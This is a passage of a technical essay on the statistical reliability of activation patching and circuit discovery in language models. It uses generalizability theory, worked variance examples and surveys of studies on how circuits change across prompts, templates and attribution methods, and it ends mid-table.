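### Subtracting one run from another

The second subtraction, patched minus clean, is more like a gain score. Both logit differences are meaningful on their own, and they usually correlate because they come from the same prompt. If "John" is a common name, or the sentence gives an unusually strong cue, that will tend to affect both runs.

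Part of the cancellation is exact because patching an attention head changes only what that head writes to the residual stream and what later layers compute from it. Earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer write the same numbers in both runs, so their direct contributions to the logit difference cancel, apart from the rescaling by the final normalisation step. Subtracting the scores of two exams taken a month apart gives no such exact cancellation.

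Suppose that the clean and patched logit differences each have a variance of 1 across prompts and correlate at 0.9. The variance of the patching effect is then

$$1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$$

Averaged over 100 prompts, the effect has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2/100} = 0.045$. If a researcher instead ran the clean model on one set of 100 prompts and the patched model on another, the variances would add to 2 and the standard error would be 0.141. Matching the paired standard error would then take ten times as many prompts. An average effect of −0.5 is 11 standard errors from zero with pairing and 3.5 without it.

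The high correlation that made gain scores look unreliable is therefore an advantage when estimating an average effect, but not every patch produces one. For instance, replacing the whole residual stream at the last position makes the model give the counterfactual prompt's answer, and the resulting logit difference may correlate only weakly with the clean one. As with gain scores, if the correlation were below 0.5, the effect would vary more than either run does.

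Suppose the researcher wants to know which prompts depend most on the head. A prompt about John, Mary and a drink should keep roughly the same place in the ranking if "gave a drink to" becomes "handed a drink to". Say that incidental wording contributes 0.08 to each run's variance of 1, independently in the two runs, so each run has a reliability of 0.92 for ranking prompts. The effect contains both wording errors, which together contribute 0.16 to its variance of 0.2, so its reliability is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2. The average effect is still 11 standard errors from zero, so this is the reliability paradox again, with prompts instead of people.

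The assumption of independent errors is harsh, however, because both runs use the same wording. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, discuss the same issue in recordings of brain activity. When two signals come from the same moment, such as from opposite sides of the head, researchers can estimate how far their errors move together. When the signals come from separate trials, they set that covariance to zero. Patching belongs with the simultaneous recordings, since a researcher can reword a prompt and rerun it both with and without the patch. If the total variances and the correlation of 0.9 stay as they are, the result depends on how strongly the two wording errors correlate:

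| Correlation between the two wording errors | Error variance in the effect | Reliability for ranking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the effect is as reliable as either run. Whether the textbook warning applies therefore depends on a quantity that researchers could measure by rewording prompts but can't infer from the correlation between clean and patched scores.

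### What researchers want to rank

Generalizability theory, an extension of classical test theory that Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, has terms for these distinctions. The object of measurement is whatever a researcher wants to tell apart. A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the prompt or template. The universe score, which replaces the true score, is the object's average score over all the conditions the researcher would accept.

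The object doesn't have to be a person. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) it is a rating item paired with a transcript, and the language model and its prompt are facets. For patching there are at least four candidates:

| Question | Object of measurement | What counts as signal | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which prompts depend most on this head? | Prompts | Differences between prompts in the head's effect | Incidental wording, choice of counterfactual |
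| Which heads matter most for this task? | Components | Differences between heads in their mean effects | Choice of prompts, template and counterfactual |
| Which proposed circuit best reproduces the behaviour? | Circuits | Differences in mean faithfulness | Choice of prompts and replacement activations |
| Which model relies most on this kind of head? | Models | Differences between models | Choice of prompts, training seed |

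The variation in a head's effect across prompts is signal for the first question and error for the second, so whether the logit difference is reliable depends on which question it is used to answer. Someone who only asks whether a head has any effect on average isn't ranking anything, so they need the standard error rather than the reliability coefficient.

For the second question, a component's universe score is its mean effect over every acceptable prompt and counterfactual. This is close to the expected effect that Méloux and colleagues say circuit discovery is meant to estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also treats patching scores as expectations over sampled inputs and interventions. It clips its normalised score to between 0 and 1 on each prompt, so a component whose restoration makes the answer worse scores the same as one that has no effect.

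In the running example, let the true mean effects of the components have a variance of 0.09. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error variance from 0.2 to 0.002, and the reliability for ranking components is

$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.002} = 0.98$$

The scores that ranked prompts with a reliability of 0.2 can rank components almost perfectly, because the researcher averaged over 100 prompts and the components differ from each other much more than the prompts did.

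That 0.98 applies only to new prompts of the same kind. If all 100 prompts use one template, the template is what Rocha and colleagues call a hidden facet, a condition with only one level in the data, so nobody can estimate its contribution. Suppose that any one template strengthens some heads and weakens others, adding 0.02 to the variance between heads. The researcher would still calculate a reliability of 0.11/0.112, or 0.98, because the template's influence looks like real differences between heads. The reliability for ranking heads across all acceptable templates would be 0.09/0.112, or 0.80. Ten times as many prompts from the same template would raise it only to 0.82.

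A template that raised every head's effect by the same amount would do less harm, because it would not change how the heads rank. It would still affect claims about absolute size, such as a minimum effect or level of faithfulness.

Researchers can also decide not to generalise. In Kishore's simulation, treating the three models as the only ones of interest raised the reliability of the averaged grades from 0.93 to 0.98, but the higher figure applies only to claims about the grades those three models would give. Researchers studying a circuit can likewise restrict their claims to GPT-2 small and one template. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly argue that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompt distribution used.

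### From a reliable ranking to an unstable circuit

Even with a reliability of 0.98, which most psychologists would consider very high, a second set of prompts might produce a different circuit, because a circuit depends on which components fall above a cut-off.

Two edges with true mean effects of 0.010 and 0.012 would be hard to rank from 100 prompts if each estimate had a standard error of 0.045. With independent errors, the difference between the estimates would have a standard error of 0.063, about 30 times the true gap, and a researcher would put the edges in the right order 51% of the time. If the two effects had a correlation of 0.9 across prompts, that would rise to 54%.

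As a circuit example, suppose a model has 1,000 edges. Ten have a true effect of 3, and the true effects of the other 990 are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. (The signs don't matter here.) The variance of the true effects is again about 0.09, nearly all of it from the ten strong edges, and the reliability is again 0.98. Among the 990 weak edges alone, the reliability of the same scores is only 0.02.

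*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows the same dependence on spread. Zhu simulated a language model grading answers against checklists with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, and the reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Likewise, a high coefficient over all of a model's edges may mainly reflect that a few edges matter a lot and most don't.

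Suppose two teams each write 100 prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. If each keeps ten, they will find the same circuit. If each keeps 20, both circuits will contain the same ten strong edges, but the rest will be weak edges whose scores happened to come out high, and almost none of those will appear in both circuits. The circuits will share about 10 of 30 distinct edges, a Jaccard index of about 0.33. With 50 edges each, the index falls to about 0.13.

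The two teams' 20-edge circuits make the same choice about 98% of edges, but only because both leave out almost all of them. Rocha and colleagues describe a psychometric coefficient designed for cut-offs, which adds the squared distance between the average score and the cut-off to the true variance. It is also about 0.98 in this example, so it doesn't help much either. Zhu warns against reading this coefficient as the probability of a correct decision. On the checklist answers, it was between 0.54 and 0.68 for verdicts that contained no errors.

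The weak edges in each circuit will also look far more important than they are. The ten that a team selects will average about 0.13 on the prompts used to select them and about 0.01 on fresh prompts. Cronbach and Furby's warning about picking out individuals by their raw gains applies here. Shrinking every score by the overall reliability of 0.98, as Lord's method would, removes almost none of this inflation.

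The least realistic assumption in the example is that weak and strong edges are equally noisy. Méloux and colleagues found that exact edge scores in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation of about half their mean, so weak edges varied less in absolute terms. If the example used that noise level, a researcher with 100 prompts would order the edges at 0.010 and 0.012 correctly more than 99% of the time, and the overall reliability would exceed 0.99. Yet the circuits of 20 edges would still share only about two of their ten weak edges, for a Jaccard index of about 0.4. The overlap is low because so many edges score close to the cut-off. The weak edges are on average 0.00002 apart, while the standard error for those near the top of their range is 0.001, so dozens of edges could plausibly take the last ten places.

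Whether the instability is harmful depends on the claim being made about the circuit. If effects are additive, ten weak edges contribute at most 0.2 to the logit difference, compared with 30 from the strong ones, so the two circuits would be about equally faithful. Either would work for someone who only wants a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but explaining what a particular weak edge does for the task first requires checking that the edge still appears in the circuit with a new set of prompts.

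Real circuits seem to have a small core and a large remainder that varies. When Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on a task about comparing years, 464 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Borderline edges could cause this instability, but so could the existence of several different circuits that explain the behaviour equally well. Enough prompts would eventually settle the order of all 1,000 edges in the invented model, but no number of prompts would single out one of several equally good circuits.

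## How much do scores and circuits change when the prompts change?

If a circuit's borderline edges keep changing, using more prompts of the same kind should make the circuit more stable. More prompts won't help if the model uses different circuits for different prompts, because the average will still mix them. Several groups have tried to distinguish these cases by resampling prompts, generating new ones and rewording them.

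### Resampled, new and reworded prompts

Méloux and colleagues ran circuit discovery repeatedly on three tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and Greater-Than. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. In Greater-Than, it has to finish a phrase such as "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They scored Greater-Than by a difference in probability and the other two tasks by logit difference. The models were GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's more recent Llama-3.2-1B. They scored edges with EAP-IG, a fast gradient-based approximation of patching.

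They changed the data in three ways. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 datasets with replacement from one original dataset, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They also generated entirely new datasets, and they paraphrased prompts for every task except subject-verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to reword. Each time, they calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They also calculated the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which a circuit and the full model give different answers.

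| What changed | Jaccard index, all results | Circuit error, all results | Jaccard index, matched results | Circuit error, matched results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The matched columns average only the five combinations of model and task that went through all three changes. They exclude subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small's circuit usually had a single edge. That edge appeared every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1, which raised the overall averages for the bootstrap and the new datasets. In the matched columns, paraphrasing and new datasets have similar averages, while the bootstrap's is even lower than its overall average.

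### Does noisy scoring explain the bootstrap result?

Méloux and colleagues attribute the low bootstrap figure to how much each edge's effect varies between prompts, which for exact effects often meant a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. But a circuit depends on average effects, and averaging reduces this variation quickly:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{\text{mean}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

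The standard error is 5% of an edge's effect with 100 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000. If one edge's true effect is 7% larger than another's and their errors are independent, a new set of 100 prompts would put them in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Noise of this size can change which edges near the cut-off are included, but it would rarely exclude an edge with twice the effect of those edges. Gradient-based scores can be noisier than exact ones, so 5% may be too low for the scores that produced these circuits.

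Duplicated prompts are another possible explanation. If a dataset has 100 prompts and the researcher draws 100 times with replacement, each prompt has a 37% chance of never coming up, so a bootstrap sample contains only about 63 distinct prompts. It therefore holds less information than 100 fresh prompts would. On the other hand, any two bootstrap samples have about 40 prompts in common, which makes them more alike. For averages, the two effects cancel. If an edge's effect has variance $\sigma^2$ across prompts, then

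$$\text{var}(\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2) \approx \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

both for two bootstrap samples of size $n$ and for two fresh datasets of size $n$. Statisticians use the bootstrap precisely because it imitates new data in this way. It is less dependable for hard cut-offs than for averages, but all the bootstrap samples inherit the same flukes from the original dataset, which should make their circuits agree more often on weak edges. Duplicates are therefore a poor explanation for an index of 0.43 where new datasets gave 0.75.

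The original dataset is a more likely cause. On indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits for base Llama disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. When Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG once on fixed data to compare settings, the resulting circuit also disagreed on 65%. The bootstrap and fixed-data rates were the same for the instruction-tuned Llama (69%) and GPT-2 small (11%). The fixed-data circuits were already worse than the ones from new datasets, so resampling didn't make them worse. The paper doesn't give the size of either kind of dataset. If the new ones were four times as large, their averages would have half the noise.

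Differences between circuits also look larger when the circuits are small. The Llama circuit from the fixed data had only seven edges. Replacing one of them lowers the Jaccard index to 6/8 (0.75), and replacing three lowers it to 4/10 (0.40). Researchers who use this kind of method also usually prune edges that no longer connect to the rest of the circuit, so losing one edge can remove several others. That may be why the bootstrap overlaps for base Llama varied so widely, with a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Some pairs of circuits were nearly identical, and others had almost nothing in common.

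So the bootstrap figures show that this procedure can give very different circuits on slightly different data. But we can't conclude from them that resampling changes a circuit more than rewording does, because the starting data also differed in that comparison.

### Noise in a circuit's faithfulness

A fixed circuit's measured faithfulness depends on the test prompts. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) estimated this variation for 200-prompt test sets in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They drew two bootstrap samples from a test set, computed the same circuit's faithfulness on each, and repeated this 2,000 times. Their "noise floor" is the difference in faithfulness that 95% of these pairs did not exceed.

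The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, where 100 means that the circuit matches the full model. The floors were as low as 1.3 points for addition problems and as high as 21.9 for entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists several objects with the box each one is in, and the model has to name the object in one particular box. (Rai and colleagues excluded one type of prompt with a floor of about 122 points, because the full model and the empty circuit scored almost the same on it.)

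These floors apply to the difference between two estimates, which is more uncertain than either estimate alone. If the errors are roughly normal, the floor is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error of a single estimate. The median floor then implies a standard error of about 2 points, so a faithfulness of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.89. In the noisiest case the interval would be about 0.70 to 1.00, too wide to tell a mediocre circuit from an excellent one.

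### A separate circuit for every prompt

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in many templates, and scored every edge on each prompt separately before averaging. They then built a circuit for each prompt and compared all the circuits with one another. For most tasks they chose a circuit size at which the average departure from perfect faithfulness was below 0.2.

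Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. Random choice of prompts within one template could hardly produce such a clean division. They scored this task by a difference in probability, but circuits also depended on the template when they used logit differences for indirect object identification. That result is weaker, because even circuits with nearly a fifth of the model's edges missed the faithfulness target.

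They also tried one prompt's circuit on another prompt. One prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb should be plural. The other was "The teachers the parent", where the next verb should be singular, as in "The teachers the parent knows". The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared 164, a Jaccard index of 0.13. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 17 edges.

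| What ran | Lead of the correct verb form, "senators" prompt | Lead of the correct verb form, "teachers" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.353 | 0.120 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.336 | 0.072 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.257 | −0.224 |

The numbers are differences in probability. The "teachers" circuit still gave the right answer on the "senators" prompt, but the "senators" circuit made the model prefer the wrong verb form on the "teachers" prompt. This one selected pair shows that a transferred circuit can reverse the behaviour, but not how often that happens.

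The two prompts differ in style and also in the position of the noun that determines the verb. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the information about singular or plural is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the other prompt, the noun is near the start, and attention heads have to carry that information forward. A linguist would call both tasks subject-verb agreement, but only the second requires this extra step. Wu and colleagues argue that a person could solve both with a single procedure, so a model with separate circuits must contain redundant algorithms. Another possibility is that the model doesn't need the extra step when the noun is the last word, so some of the division between templates may reflect the noun's position.

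Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparsity would merge the circuits. They used models that Gao and colleagues had trained with most weights set to zero, which makes the circuits for a task smaller. The tasks, drawn from Python code, were to choose a closing quotation mark that matches the opening one and to predict what follows "else" or "elif". Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges.

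| Model | Overlap between templates, quotation marks | Overlap between templates, else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Sparse model with similar test loss | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Least sparse in a series of models | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Most sparse in the same series | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The sparse model's circuits for different templates overlapped no more than those of the comparable dense model. This overlap rose as models became sparser, but so did the overlap between circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may have reused their few remaining connections across tasks without learning a common method for all the templates.

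The circuits for these templates also overlap much more than those for the two groups in GPT-2 small. Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.37 share 54% of their edges, whereas two random circuits of this size would share about 5%. Wu and colleagues describe the overlap as low, but the circuits could still all have a large set of edges in common.

Circuits also differed between prompts in a study that did not use patching. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced the flow of information on single prompts for indirect object identification. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, different templates produced systematically different circuits, and prompts clustered into families with similar circuits. Because the method does not rely on patching,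 template dependence is unlikely to be only a by-product of noisy patching scores. But the same head could keep its general role, such as copying a name to the output, while receiving different internal signals under different templates. Two circuits may therefore look similar if a researcher only lists their heads, even when tracing the signals would show differences.

Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers a task, because a task can appear in countless templates. In the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they call finding one "impossible", but in the paper they write that it "may be challenging". The paper's wording fits the evidence better. An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits, and their own figures show many templates sharing one.

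### How an average can hide two circuits

Wu and colleagues credit Méloux and colleagues with showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits. In the latest version of that work, though, circuits from paraphrased datasets are the most stable, with an index of about 0.80. Both results can be right, because Méloux and colleagues compared averages over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts. An average can be very stable without describing any one template. Suppose three edges have these invented effects:

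| Edge | Effect in template A | Effect in template B | Average, half A and half B | Average, 80% A and 20% B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With equal numbers of prompts from each template, a two-edge circuit contains edges 1 and 2. No prompt uses both edges, and the circuit leaves out edge 3, the only one that matters in both templates. With enough prompts, every bootstrap sample would give this circuit, so its Jaccard index would be close to 1. A second team that happened to write 80% of its prompts in template A would find edges 1 and 3 just as consistently. Resampling within either dataset would not reveal that the teams disagree.

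Rai and colleagues deliberately produced this situation by mixing prompts from unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one circuit using addition prompts, one using entity-binding prompts and one using an equal mixture of both. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
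| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit worked on the other's task, but the mixed circuit worked on both. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit was therefore mostly two circuits combined, though someone who saw only its faithfulness scores could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

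Mixing doesn't always work this way. With EAP, a cruder approximation than EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks reached 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it mainly captured addition. Still, the mixture results show that high faithfulness on a varied dataset is no evidence that the model treats all the prompts alike.

### Testing circuits on other versions of a task

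It is harder to establish whether this happens within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: indirect object identification, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. They compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people, the order of names, or whether the prompt used real names or labels like "Person X". For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others.

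They then ran each circuit on the other variant's test prompts. They counted a failure if it did worse than the circuit found for that variant by more than the noise floor.

| Task | Pairs that work both ways | Pairs that work one way | Pairs that work neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
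| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Of 272 transfers, counting each direction separately, 100 failed. If every circuit had worked as well as the one it replaced, test-set noise of the assumed size would have caused at most about seven failures, so chance in the test prompts can't explain the result.

The noise floor is an imperfect threshold, however. Rai and colleagues ran both circuits on the same 200 prompts, so some of the noise in their faithfulness scores should cancel, as it does when a patched run and a clean run share a prompt. The floor comes from independent samples, where this noise doesn't cancel, so some real failures probably fall below it. The floor also leaves out variation from circuit discovery, which would raise it. Another 600 prompts of the same variant would have given a somewhat different circuit, which might have done better or worse. Finding two circuits for every variant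 and exchanging those would measure this variation.

The one-way results are also hard to interpret. A circuit for three people might contain everything needed for two people plus something extra, which would mean the model extends one mechanism. Two partly overlapping mechanisms could produce the same result. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that failed both ways, about 5% of the total, as strong evidence of different mechanisms.

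Some differences were gradual. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for retrieving one of eight items transferred less well to more distant positions. The circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth. This looks more like a changing mix of components than two separate circuits, so any division into groups would be partly arbitrary.

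Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before averaging them, which they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their method records which edges matter on each prompt, clusters the prompts by these patterns and then finds a circuit for each cluster. It doesn't need to know which template a prompt came from. On mixtures of unrelated tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed both ways. In these tests, 100% of the indirect object prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

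The circuits from those clusters gave less clear results. Different circuits worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, but random groups produced a similar division in two pairs. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, clustering wasn't consistently better than splitting the prompts at random. Clustering can suggest where to look for different mechanisms, but the transfer test is still needed because the algorithm will divide the prompts whether or not the mechanisms differ.

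### Different edges that do the same work

Makou and colleagues found many circuits that differed in structure but could replace one another. In their main task, which was copying, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words, later sees the start of that sequence again, and has to predict the word that came next the first time. They kept the rule and format fixed and varied only how common the words were in the training data. They independently generated three datasets for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. With five Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

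They found the circuits with ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if doing so barely changes the model's output distribution. ACDC doesn't use the logit difference, so their numbers are better evidence about circuits in general than about this metric.

The results also show how much circuits vary between fresh datasets when each circuit is found using 1,050 prompts. In the smallest model, circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.795. In the largest, the index was 0.385, so circuits of equal size would share only a little over half their edges. Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less, with indices of 0.763 and 0.366. Most of the disagreement between bands was therefore also present between datasets from the same band.

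These differences had almost no effect on performance. A circuit from one dataset did about as well on test prompts from another dataset in the same band, with an accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017. Makou and colleagues also tested the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits by adding them to the edges common to all five conditions. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, so edges that looked specialised for rare words also helped with common words.

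The paper calls this "phantom specialization" and attributes it to the model having several routes that can do the same job, of which ACDC keeps only some. Small differences between prompts can change which routes ACDC keeps without changing how the model solves the task.

To test whether their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small models on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Before looking for circuits, they confirmed in six models that disabling attention heads damaged copying and disabling MLP layers damaged the memorised answers. The circuits they then found for the two rules had a Jaccard index of only 0.21, and swapping them reduced accuracy from 99.9% to 58%.

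The table shows these results alongside the entity-binding example from Rai and colleagues. Performance is measured as accuracy in the first two rows and faithfulness in the last.

| What differed | Jaccard index between conditions | Performance on own prompts | Performance on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, Pythia-1.4b | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Rule, small trained models | 0.21 | 0.999 | 0.58 |
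| First or eighth item, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Edge overlap alone is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. The entity-binding circuits overlapped slightly more than the word-frequency circuits but transferred far worse. The overlap indices aren't strictly comparable because the sizes and methods differ, but Rai and colleagues found the same problem within their own study. Pairs that worked in both directions had a median index of 0.54, and pairs that worked in only one had a median of 0.55.

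Makou and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to how researchers evaluate circuits. Many studies keep every outgoing edge from a selected component, even if the search selected only one of them. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions achieved 12% accuracy alone, and keeping all the other edges from the same components added 85 percentage points. Keeping every edge therefore makes one small shared circuit seem to explain almost everything, whereas testing only the selected edges shows that the circuit needs more of them and that the search could have chosen different ones.

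Including every edge that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between that core and the full circuits in every model except the smallest, where low accuracy made the estimate unstable. Keeping only the edges that every circuit contains can therefore discard much of the mechanism, because it excludes alternative routes that only some circuits include.

Wu and colleagues replaced the activations on every edge outside the circuit, so looser evaluation can't explain their template results. They changed the sentence structure by moving the important noun to different places. Makou and colleagues repeated part of their word-frequency study on subject-verb agreement and again found broad transfer, but they kept one kind of sentence and varied the frequency of its nouns, so their results don't show what happens when the structure changes.

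Even for word frequency, transfer was uneven in a way the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits from common words reached 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On subject-verb agreement, the imbalance reversed in most models. Accuracy is also less sensitive than the logit difference. Two circuits can both give the same word the higher logit, one by 5 logits and the other by 0.1, so equal accuracy doesn't imply equal faithfulness as other researchers measure it.

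### When averaging over templates makes sense

The evidence mostly supports averaging over prompts that share a template. New prompts change which edges a search selects, but circuits found on different datasets tend to perform similarly. The same seems true when only word frequency changes. Differences between sentence structures are harder to dismiss as error, because some circuits found on one structure fail completely on another. But complete failure in both directions was rare, even among variants that Rai and colleagues had designed to differ.

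The right treatment also depends on the claim. Someone who wants a head's average importance across ordinary ways of phrasing a task can treat templates as another source of sampling error. In the earlier invented example, 100 prompts from a single template gave a reliability of 0.80 for ranking heads across templates, because each template added a variance of 0.02. Spreading the same 100 prompts over five templates would cut that contribution to 0.004 and raise the reliability to

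$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.004 + 0.002} = 0.94$$

without a single extra run of the model. But this is the reliability of an average. If a head does all the work in one template and none in another, its average can be precise to three decimal places and still be wrong for both.

Someone who wants to explain how the model produces its answers, or to change its behaviour by intervening on a circuit, needs to know whether the model's mechanism changes with the template. They can't tell from a stable average, a high faithfulness score or low edge overlap. Running each template's circuit on the other templates is more informative, provided the researcher also swaps circuits between datasets built from the same template, to see how much faithfulness is lost when only the sample changes.

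Wu and colleagues propose a more radical solution, defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Every task would then have a consistent circuit by definition. But nobody could tell from reading a new prompt whether it belonged to the task, and finding a circuit on known prompts would give no assurance that a new prompt engages it too.

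## How much do the estimation method and its settings change the result?

Most of the circuits compared so far came from estimated rather than exact patching effects. Researchers who use an estimate must choose a formula, a number of steps, a way of combining scores and a kind of replacement activation. Each choice can change the circuit, and the formula can also introduce errors that resampling cannot reveal.

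### From a slope to a patching effect

Suppose one attention head's activation is a single number $a$, and the rest of the model turns it into this logit difference:

$$m(a) = \frac{4a}{1+a}$$

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out. If the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, patching the head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0, an exact effect of −3.

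Attribution patching, called EAP when the components are edges, replaces the curve with a straight line. It multiplies the change in the activation by the gradient, which is the slope of the logit difference at the original activation. The slope of this curve is $4/(1+a)^2$, or 0.25 at $a = 3$, so the estimate is −3 × 0.25 = −0.75. This misses three quarters of the effect because the head is on the flat part of the curve. The method needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, to score every edge on a pair of prompts.

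Taking the slope at the counterfactual activation instead would give −3 × 4 = −12. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. The slopes at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 average 0.96, which gives an estimate of −2.9. With more points, the estimate approaches −3, because a curve's average slope times the distance covered equals its total change.

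This works so well because the activation moves evenly and nothing else changes. The usual version of EAP-IG instead blends the two prompts' input embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens, in equal steps, so every activation in the model changes at once, each at its own rate. A researcher could follow each head's path separately, but Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

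### Weighting each slope by the activation's movement

Wu and colleagues designed CEAP to allow for this uneven pace. Let $g_k$ be the slope at step $k$ of $K$, and $a_k$ the activation there. The two scores are

$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a_K - a_0) \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

EAP-IG weights every slope equally, while CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves during that step. CEAP's weighted sum is the activation's conductance.

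Their proof includes an example in which the output is the sum of two branches. As the input moves from one prompt to the other, the activation in branch 1 changes like this:

| Part of the path | Movement of the activation | Slope of the output | Movement × slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 2/3, and CEAP gives exactly that. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9, which is too high because most of the movement happens where the slope is zero. In branch 2, the activation moves by 3 with a constant slope of 1/3, so both methods give 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks branch 1 above branch 2, although patching branch 2 changes the output more.

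Wu and colleagues prove that conductance never makes this mistake when the output is a plain sum of branches. In that case, a branch with a larger patching effect always gets a larger absolute score, a property they call additive order preservation. It holds because adding up slope times movement along a branch recovers that branch's change in output. But components of a transformer also feed into one another, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee the right order.

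They then compared the two methods on real models. They drew four datasets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 per task, found a circuit on each, and calculated the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, in four models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. This would be expected if the uneven pace differs between prompts, because EAP-IG's weighting error would then add its own variation. Six overlaps between four datasets are limited evidence for any one setting, but the pattern held across models and tasks.

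The more stable circuits weren't consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that both methods score edges along a path on which the whole model changes smoothly, but testing a circuit fixes the excluded edges at their counterfactual values, so the activations no longer follow that path.

### Why more prompts don't remove the error

The gradient estimate in the saturating example is wrong in the same direction every time. Here are three prompts on which the head's original activation differs, with a counterfactual activation of 0 each time:

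| Original activation | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
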